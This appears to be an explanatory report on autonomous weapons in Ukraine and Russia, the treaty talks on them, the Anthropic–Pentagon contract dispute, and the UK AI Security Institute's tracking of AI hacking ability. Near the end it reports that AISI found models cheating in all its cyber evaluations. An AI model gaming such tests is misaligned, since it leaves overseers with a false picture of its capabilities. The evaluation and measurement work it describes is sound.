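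In UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now studies battlefield lessons for a Ukrainian regiment, calls target lock, which lets a drone hit its target after losing contact with its operator, very useful. He also says people are still heavily involved in controlling every system now in the field. Target lock also helps when there is no jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose the connection in a steep dive, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells target lock as a separate module that fits several models of drone.

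Software did somewhat more in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and attacked air bases, hitting 41 aircraft by its own count. Ukraine said the drones used AI to continue along a planned route when they lost their signal, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. People had still chosen the bases and the kind of aircraft months in advance.

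Good figures on how much this helps are scarce. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 6.7 drones per hit without the software and 1.3 with it, so adding it has the same effect on hits as making five times as many drones. But this is not a controlled comparison. Pilots may use drones with autonomous guidance on easier targets, and drones without it do much worse on days with heavy jamming.

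Drone production has grown enormously. According to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*, Pentagon official Travis Metz said in July 2026 that Ukraine would make 6 to 7 million small attack drones that year. The Pentagon's $1.1 billion programme will have ordered just under 200,000 by February 2027. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, attributes about 95% of Russian losses at the front to drones. He has spent years promoting drones, so the true share may be lower.

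Nearly all these drones have human pilots. Russell and his co-authors expected production to soar once drones no longer needed pilots, but it soared while they still did. Ukraine trained large numbers of pilots, which is possible for a country at war but not for a terrorist group.

### Attacks in which no person chose the target

Reports in 2023 described Ukrainian drones that could find and attack targets without human help. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* notes that they were for use against vehicles and that nobody had reported any deaths.

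In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovsky, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told New Scientist that a military unit had tested ten fully autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. According to TSN's *Как украинские дроны с ШИ впервые в истории сами решили убить оккупантов*, the drones flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. They sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he says in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026).

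The unit later sent piloted drones to the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Nobody has a recording of the attack, and Kokhanovsky, who supplied the technology, was not there. Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about it. Because artillery and piloted drones were also killing people there, finding bodies afterwards is fairly weak evidence of what killed them. On the other hand, the claim was embarrassing as well as good publicity, since Ukraine forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovsky said the test was a single trial that the army never extended.

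The best-documented case is Russian. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone called a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that no human was guiding the drone:

- It was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
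- The drones that investigators examined had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which can run image-recognition software.
- One of these computers was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain along the route and code that, according to Ukrainian experts, showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

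The operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station. Investigators believe its software was supposed to pick a target there by itself, probably propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system killed civilians.

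A person chose the petrol station, and the software chose to hit the propane tank there, much as some anti-ship missiles have long selected which part of a ship to hit. Whether a human chose the target therefore depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. Neither a person nor the software chose the three victims, who died because a drone hit the wrong thing. That has happened with every kind of bomb, although a pilot watching the video might have seen the building or the people and turned away.

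So the machine had the least freedom in the attack with the best evidence. The Ukrainian test, in which drones were free to kill anyone they found in an area, is much closer to what the 2015 letter described, but the evidence for it is mostly one manufacturer's own account.

### The Middle East and Sudan

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that AI software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving an attack. The Israeli army said that analysts had to verify each target independently. If the report is right, the software had a large part in selecting people to attack, and humans did the rest. This is the reverse of target lock, in which a person selects the target and the software guides the weapon to it.

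Israel has also carried out an assassination close to the hypothetical one in the letter. In November 2020 it killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun mounted on a parked truck. According to The New York Times, AI corrected the aim for delays in the satellite link, but a sniper in another country fired the gun.

The war in Sudan is a test of the prediction about ethnic killing. In September 2025, a drone strike killed more than 70 people at a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher. Nothing in news reports suggested that the drone had chosen the target itself. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, captured the city the following month, and its fighters killed large numbers of civilians, many because of their ethnicity. The need for soldiers' consent gave civilians little protection there, because the group had enough men willing to kill them.

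Armed groups have used many cheap drones at once since at least January 2018, when more than a dozen homemade drones attacked Russian forces in Syria. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* puts their cost at about $200 each. An older War on the Rocks review, *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, found that such groups had used swarms sparingly.

### Why human involvement is hard to verify

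A drone that a person aims can be physically identical to one that aims itself. The two may differ only in one software setting, and the explosion usually destroys the computer. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some of the drones failed to explode. Even so, the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The newspaper photographed the insides of two others.

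The missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering by radio at the end. An operator could still have loaded a picture of one particular tank before launch. Many drones in Ukraine also send no radio signals because a person flies them through a fibre-optic cable, though investigators would normally find the spool. Only the code can show whether the software was looking for one object or a whole class of objects, and the people who examined it in this case work for one side in the war. The test near Bakhmut may have left no record of what the drone did, because an autonomous drone doesn't need to send video to anyone.

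Nearly everyone who knows whether an attack was autonomous has a reason to misreport it. Manufacturers can exaggerate autonomy to sell drones, as Kokhanovsky may have done, or deny it to avoid a scandal, as the maker of the Kargu-2 may have done. An army under attack gains sympathy by describing the enemy's weapons as killer robots, but will keep quiet if it breaks its own rules. We should therefore expect both false reports of autonomous attacks and real ones that go unreported.

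### A series of small steps

Autonomy in weapons has developed step by step. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russia's self-targeting weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, points out that Tomahawk missiles were already navigating in the 1980s by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Small drones can now do the same with an ordinary camera and a cheap computer. Jamming made this worthwhile, first for navigating without satellites and then for following a marked target after the radio link failed. Image recognition added the ability to search for a type of object.

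The hardware has improved roughly as expected. In 2018, Turchin noted that the best self-driving systems used about 500 watts and weighed several kilograms, and he expected a version small enough for a drone to take at least five to ten years. Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer costs a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian investigators have found it in several Russian weapons. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists two other drones that use it, the V2U and the MS001. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding one in a cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted such exports. Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia but acknowledges that resellers stock them widely.

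A drone that can follow a truck its pilot has marked could attack any truck it finds with the same aircraft, explosive and computer, but its software would have to be much more reliable because no pilot would have confirmed that the truck belongs to the enemy. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could malfunction and threaten civilians or its own side, and expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term. Fedorov once called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons", but the Dnes.bg profile that quotes him, *Настъпват роботите-убийци*, describes the use of AI in Ukraine's weapons as still in its infancy. Some Ukrainian commanders think his plans have little to do with life in the trenches.

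Even if the technology improves gradually, the number of weapons that choose their own targets could still jump within months if a government changes a rule. Suppose that a suitable computer costs $300. Fitting one to each of 6 million drones would cost $1.8 billion, a large but possible sum for a country at war. Drones that already carry such a computer might need only new software and permission to use it. Kokhanovsky says that the Ukrainian government is discussing with manufacturers whether to relax its ban, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes plans for a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a human only at the last step.

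### How the predictions have done

The last column gives the confidence in each verdict. It is lower where a secret or unreported attack could change the answer.

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible within years, not decades (2015 letter) | Correct. Russia used self-targeting drones in Zaporizhzhia 11 years later, and Ukraine may have tested more autonomous ones in 2024. | High |
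| A third revolution in warfare (2015 letter) | Not yet. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, but people fly most of them. | Medium |
| A global arms race (2015 letter) | Mostly correct. Russia and Ukraine are both testing self-targeting drones, and other major armies are adding autonomy. | Medium |
| Cheap mass production (2015 letter) | Half correct. Ukraine makes millions of cheap drones a year, but few can choose a target. | High |
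| Sale on the black market (2015 letter) | Unconfirmed for complete weapons. The computers are easy to buy through resellers. | Low |
| Use for assassination and ethnic killing (2015 letter) | No confirmed case with an autonomous weapon. Killers have used piloted weapons and gunmen. | Medium |
| Mass attacks by terrorists with autonomous drones (*Slaughterbots*) | No confirmed case. | Medium |
| No effective defence (*Slaughterbots*) | Wrong as stated. Jamming, nets and interceptors stop many drones, but enough get through to cause most losses at the front. | High |
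| Governments will not mass-produce micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction (Scharre) | Correct so far. Armies have bought larger drones, mainly to attack soldiers and equipment. | Medium |
| Production will soar once drones need no pilot (Russell and co-authors) | Wrong about the order. Production soared while drones still had pilots. | High |

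## How states have classified autonomous weapons

Governments have argued for more than ten years about whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. International humanitarian law, which governs how people may fight wars, applies to every weapon, including those invented after it was written. If armies can obey that law while using autonomous weapons, the danger is a known one and governments mainly need to enforce the existing rules. But if obeying it requires a person to make judgements during an attack, and no one is there to do so, the existing rules leave a gap.

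### Judging an attack in advance

The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do whatever is feasible to spare civilians, including calling off an attack when circumstances change.

A soldier who can see the target can judge an attack at the moment of firing. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish news service Anews explains. That person has to judge in advance every attack the weapon might make.

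This becomes harder the longer the weapon operates. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy military trucks on a stretch of road with no civilians on it, and in any ten minutes there is a 2% chance that civilians will arrive. The chance that they arrive at some point is about 11% over an hour and about 95% over a day. Sending the drone could therefore be lawful for a ten-minute mission but reckless for a 24-hour one. The problem hardly arises with a ship's defence gun that fires only at incoming missiles.

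It is harder to judge in advance whether a person will be a lawful target than whether a truck will be, because soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are no longer lawful targets. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, doubts that machines can understand the signals humans use to recognize when this has happened.

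Even Russia, the firmest opponent of new rules, accepts that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records Russia's delegate arguing that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. So the governments agree that the law applies but disagree about whether it is sufficient.

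### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires a government that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls these reviews a legal obligation for "many states". The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

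Legal reviews are meant to catch problems with new weapons before they reach a battlefield, so good reviews would strongly support the view that existing law can handle autonomous weapons. But governments review their own weapons, mostly in secret, and Article 36 does not require them to publish the results.

Software also makes weapons harder to review. A review of one rifle remains valid for every rifle of that model, but an update to a drone's image-recognition software can change what the drone attacks without changing anything an inspector could see. A weapon that keeps learning in the field may also come to differ from the one reviewers tested. At the September meeting, France's delegate listed reviews of modified weapons among the subjects that needed more work, along with limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. The American delegate also wanted to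 discuss when and how governments should review modifications. France was open to negotiating a new instrument and the United States was much more reluctant, so concern about these reviews wasn't limited to supporters of a treaty.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The usual precedent for prohibiting a weapon before armies use it widely is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. The protocol prohibits using laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone.

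The ban on blinding lasers came before any army had used them on a large scale or come to depend on them. A Chinese manufacturer was already advertising a portable model in 1995, and that year the United States cancelled a laser weapon that critics said could blind soldiers.

Agreement was easier partly because blinding lasers offered little that armies could not do in other ways, and many people found the injury horrifying. The prohibition was also narrow. It does not cover blindness caused incidentally by a legitimate use, so armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. The protocol's drafters could also define the injury medically, as a permanent loss of sight equivalent to less than 20/200 vision with both eyes. A doctor can examine a victim for that injury, but a victim's wounds don't show whether a person or a program chose the target.

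Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in a 2015 article for Lawfare that the ban on blinding lasers was a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons, because armies already used weapons with autonomous functions and had good military reasons to want more of them. Human Rights Watch argued that year that the laser ban was a good precedent, because governments had acted on a foreseeable danger without waiting for victims.

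Crootof has the better argument against a ban on all autonomous weapons, which would prohibit guns that navies have used for decades to protect their ships. The laser protocol is a more useful precedent for a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since it prohibited one use of a technology without restricting others, much as this ban would. The narrower ban would still be harder to achieve than the laser protocol, because the war in Ukraine has given armies a strong reason to want drones that can attack soldiers without a radio link.

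### How comparisons with older weapons mislead

Lawyers usually deal with new technology by comparing it to something the law already covers. Crootof's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) examines four such comparisons and finds that each misrepresents something that matters legally.

States most often classify autonomous weapons with other weapons. This keeps responsibility with the people who use them, but it also suggests that the weapon will do roughly what its user intends. A commander who releases a drone to search an area has made only part of the legally relevant decision that a soldier makes when firing a rifle at a particular person.

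Comparing an autonomous weapon to a combatant captures the fact that it selects targets, but it also implies that the weapon can understand the law and answer for breaking it, and a court can't meaningfully punish a weapon. Crootof also considered child soldiers, who can act independently without being fully responsible for what they do. But the rules on child soldiers exist largely to protect the children, and weapons don't need this protection. The last comparison, with animals used in war, fits in that animals can be trained but not fully controlled, but it is of little practical help because there is hardly any law on the subject.

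Diplomats can reach opposite conclusions about an autonomous weapon before examining it, depending on what they compare it to. One who calls an autonomous drone a smarter missile will find the existing rules adequate, while one who calls it a robot soldier will find almost none that fit. Crootof concluded that governments need to write new law where no comparison can extend existing law far enough. Existing law can still cover parts of the problem. For example, the rules on bombs can govern a drone's explosive charge even if its choice of targets needs separate rules.

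### What the Red Cross and governments want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict well enough, as well as all autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people goes beyond existing law. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including killing wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expected the weapons to spread to police forces, where the law is stricter because officers may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC's wording would forbid governments to develop or use these weapons.

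Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Austria's delegate told the September meeting that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Panama saw so little value in repeating the same discussions that it wanted to limit them to five days a year if governments refused to negotiate.

Russia told the same meeting that it had seen no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It accepted that human control helps armies comply with the law, but wanted each government to decide what form that control should take. Under such a rule, a government could count a single order to attack everything in an area as sufficient control.

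The US delegate praised the experts for describing what is "distinctive" about autonomous weapons, but wanted the next round of talks to clarify how existing law applies to them. The United States therefore accepts that autonomous weapons are distinct without accepting that they pose a danger that existing rules don't cover. WGCU reported that the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Israel also opposed binding rules.

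India worried that a treaty could stigmatise a useful technology, and said that countries face different threats. China's position is less clear. News reports from the November conference listed it among the countries willing to support a new protocol, but in 2018 it described the weapons it had in mind as ones that nobody could switch off once started. Very few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by accepting a ban on it.

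| | Is existing law enough? | Preferred next step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | No | A treaty that bans unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons and restricts the others |
| The seven proposing states | No | Immediate negotiations on binding rules |
| France | Not in every respect | Preferably negotiations, but any mandate that all could accept |
| India | Needs further work | Longer discussions, without stigmatising the technology |
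| United States | Yes, once governments clarify how it applies | Non-binding guidelines over five years |
| Russia | Yes | More discussion, with each state choosing its own form of human control |

### The Pentagon's own rule

The United States has had a national rule on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never taken this to mean that a person must approve every target. Depending on the weapon, a person may only need to decide where, when, how and why to use it.

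The directive allows autonomous weapons, though people often mistake it for a ban. Most must pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before entering service. The officials check, among other things, that operators can understand the weapon, that it has been tested in realistic conditions, and that it will end its attack or request instructions if it cannot stay within the commander's limits on time and place.

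Some weapons can skip these reviews, including supervised guns that defend bases and crewed vehicles but do not target people. Autonomous weapons that target people are allowed with senior approval. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The directive is more detailed about testing and approval than anything governments have agreed to internationally, but it binds only one department, which can rewrite it. Congress has required the department to report changes, but not to seek permission for them.

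### What the experts agreed in September

The CCW's group of governmental experts had three years to draft elements for a possible instrument, and met for 30 days. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a final report by consensus. The report describes lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them and that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with that law. It also includes prohibitions on weapons that cannot be used lawfully, measures to reduce the risks from the others, and provisions on responsibility.

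Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the text as a sufficient basis for negotiations, but heavily watered down. Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changing provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Earlier drafts covered international law more generally, but the final version refers only to humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law. Human rights law would matter most if police forces acquired the weapons.

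When decisions require consensus, a draft can lose a rule that most participants support. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records the chair's reasons for deleting a whole paragraph from the draft. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that governments already had. According to Austria, the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing and other issues.

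The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates, who spent about 15 hours amending the draft, also removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before an attack. That requirement would have addressed the risk of an operator approving a target with little idea of why the software chose it.

Dropping predictability and explainability from the text matters more for classification than dropping design and development. The protocol on blinding lasers doesn't prohibit development either, and campaigners still cite it as the model. But unpredictability is one of the main differences between a drone that relies on machine learning and a mine. Without specific rules on that difference, the text comes closer to restating existing law. Some of the substance remains, since the chair said the risk measures rest on a requirement that people can understand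 a weapon's use and expected effects.

### Two more years of talks

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. These conferences take place only once every five years, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The seven proposing states asked the conference to launch negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a mandate to finish them within a year.

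This was ambitious but not absurd. A Human Rights Watch adviser pointed out that governments had negotiated other treaties in 15 months, and this time they already had an agreed text to start from. The obstacle was the CCW's consensus rule, which in practice lets any one of its 128 parties block a decision.

The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported that about 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent much of the last night on a few words.

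One disputed word was "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations refused to have it in the mandate, so the conference settled on a weaker verb. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the verb was "elaborate". The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument by consensus and will then recommend whether it should be legally binding.

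The mandate concerns how to apply and implement humanitarian law for autonomous weapons, which is close to the American view that the existing rules need clarifying. However, it does not rule out prohibitions. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work would establish which weapons governments could prohibit and which they could regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

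News reports differ on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. WGCU listed both among at least 50 countries seeking a strict timetable for such rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarises an article in The Guardian, listed both among the countries opposed to a binding law. France's statement in September explains some of the confusion. Its delegate said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work towards whatever everyone could accept. A reporter could fairly describe that as support for a treaty or as willingness to do without one.

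Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegation had looked for a compromise. Russia may have made agreement slower and weaker, but a treaty would still have needed the consent of the United States, which did not want binding rules either. The American delegation told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but it would not commit to a treaty on it.

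Support is broader in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution with the support of 163 states. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, described it as a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 156 supporters for the previous year's resolution. That year's text, in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), encouraged the experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations".

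These resolutions are good evidence that most governments think the existing rules need additions, but weaker evidence that they would all sign a strict treaty, because voting for a resolution does not oblige a government to give up any weapon. The gap between 163 states in New York and about 100 in Geneva exists partly because many countries have never joined the CCW.

Supporters of a treaty could take the negotiations outside the CCW, as governments frustrated with it did when they negotiated bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The CCW has not banned or restricted another type of weapon since the mid-1990s, although it adopted rules on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, but it warned in September against moving the talks outside the convention, because splitting them between several forums could deepen the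 divisions between countries.

The landmine treaty's record gives some support to both sides. The United States never ratified the treaty but gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, so a treaty can affect countries that refuse to join. But in 2024 the United States began supplying anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and a country could break it more quickly, because a government with millions of piloted drones might need only new software, while one that gave up landmines has to buy or build new ones.

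### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

While diplomats debated a treaty, the AI company Anthropic tried to set a similar limit by contract. It signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, and the department used Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks. The company's terms excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, which would have removed both exclusions.

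Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and would endanger both American soldiers and civilians. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability. Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons on principle, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine.

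The department replied that it did not want to use AI for either purpose. It considered mass surveillance of Americans already illegal and had its own policy on autonomous weapons. It objected to a private supplier deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do, perhaps in the middle of an operation. This is a serious argument, since voters can't remove the head of a company as they can a government. But the department could have bought from someone else, and a supplier is normally free to refuse work it considers unsafe.

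Instead, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. The two interim rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but free to work with other agencies. Neither decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful or safe.

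OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the February deadline. Under the published terms, the department may use OpenAI's models for any lawful purpose, but may not let them independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The agreement cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which was still in force. Since that directive does not require a person to approve each target, the clause on its own is a weaker limit than the one Anthropic wanted. OpenAI argued that its other safeguards made up for this, because its models would run only in the cloud and not on the weapons.

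## Claude Mythos Preview and the trend in hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, so that they could secure their own software. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million of free use.

Hacking was one of the few AI abilities for which a government body already had a trend to check a company's claim of a leap against. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had tracked hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models went from completing apprentice-level tasks that year to completing some expert-level ones in 2025. When Mythos Preview arrived, AISI had to judge whether the trend had broken before it had the later results that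 would normally settle the question.

### Measuring hacking in expert hours

AISI measures hacking ability with a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026 it explained the method in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

1. AISI collects tasks that each require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system.
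2. It gives each task a length. For over a third of the tasks it timed human experts, and for the others it relies on experts' estimates.
3. Each model attempts the tasks and can use at most 2.5 million tokens on each.
4. AISI uses the success rates to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This is the model's time horizon.
5. It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. The curve gives the doubling time.

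For example, AISI estimated the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. This means the model should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the ones in the test.

The cap on tokens makes models' results comparable over time but understates their abilities. AISI keeps the cap partly because recent models succeed so often without it that no horizon can be calculated.

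In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* published that figure in December. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. A planner would expect the horizon to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours in 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one.

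Other researchers found similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering time horizons measured by METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate Lyptus Research study of hacking, which involved ten professional security experts and used a 50% success rate.

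| Estimate | Skill | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's results | Software engineering | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

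The two Lyptus figures show how much the estimated trend depends on the starting date. They also suggest that progress in hacking ability had already sped up once before Mythos Preview, so a forecaster who extended the trend from 2019 would have been underestimating that ability well before April 2026.

### One jump or a steeper slope

Mythos Preview substantially beat both of AISI's trends. So did GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a few weeks later. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

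When a new model beats the trend, nobody can tell on the day it comes out whether the jump is isolated or the doubling time has fallen. Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of two hours for a certain date, and the new model reaches eight. If the jump is isolated, progress continues at the old rate from the higher level, and with a doubling time of 4.7 months the horizon is about 47 hours a year later. If the doubling time has fallen to three months, the horizon is 128 hours a year later.

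AISI also couldn't say how large the jump was, because its tasks were too easy. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. A tester can't measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, until the model starts to fail. A model that never fails on a 12-hour task might have a horizon of 15 hours or 150. AISI had few human timings for the six longest tasks, so their lengths were uncertain too.

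Another problem was that a new trend would have been based on only two models, released within weeks of each other. The old trend was fairly robust, since leaving out any one model moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the slope also depends on the token cap. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The higher cap raised the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, but the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because it is longer than any task in the May test.

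A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and it understates newer models' ability more than older models' because newer models make better use of a large allowance. If a measure doubles every 4.7 months, a slope 60% steeper would mean doubling about every 2.9 months. That is only a rough guide to hacking, because AISI measured the two slopes over different periods.

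So a doubling time means little without its token cap. The low cap is better for comparing models across several years, but the high cap is a better guide to danger, because a criminal or a foreign government can spend as much as the attack is worth and tokens keep getting cheaper.

Scores can also overstate a model's ability if it cheats and testers don't exclude those runs. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

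### The simulated network attack

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many steps in sequence across several machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. An average gain of six steps thus raised the number of complete attacks from none to three. All-or-nothing scoring produces this sort of sudden rise on any task with many steps.

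AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. This checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and no model had solved it before.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least three successes almost one time in five by chance. The result on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. AISI pointed out that a model can improve noticeably without a new release, which a graph with one point per product would not show.

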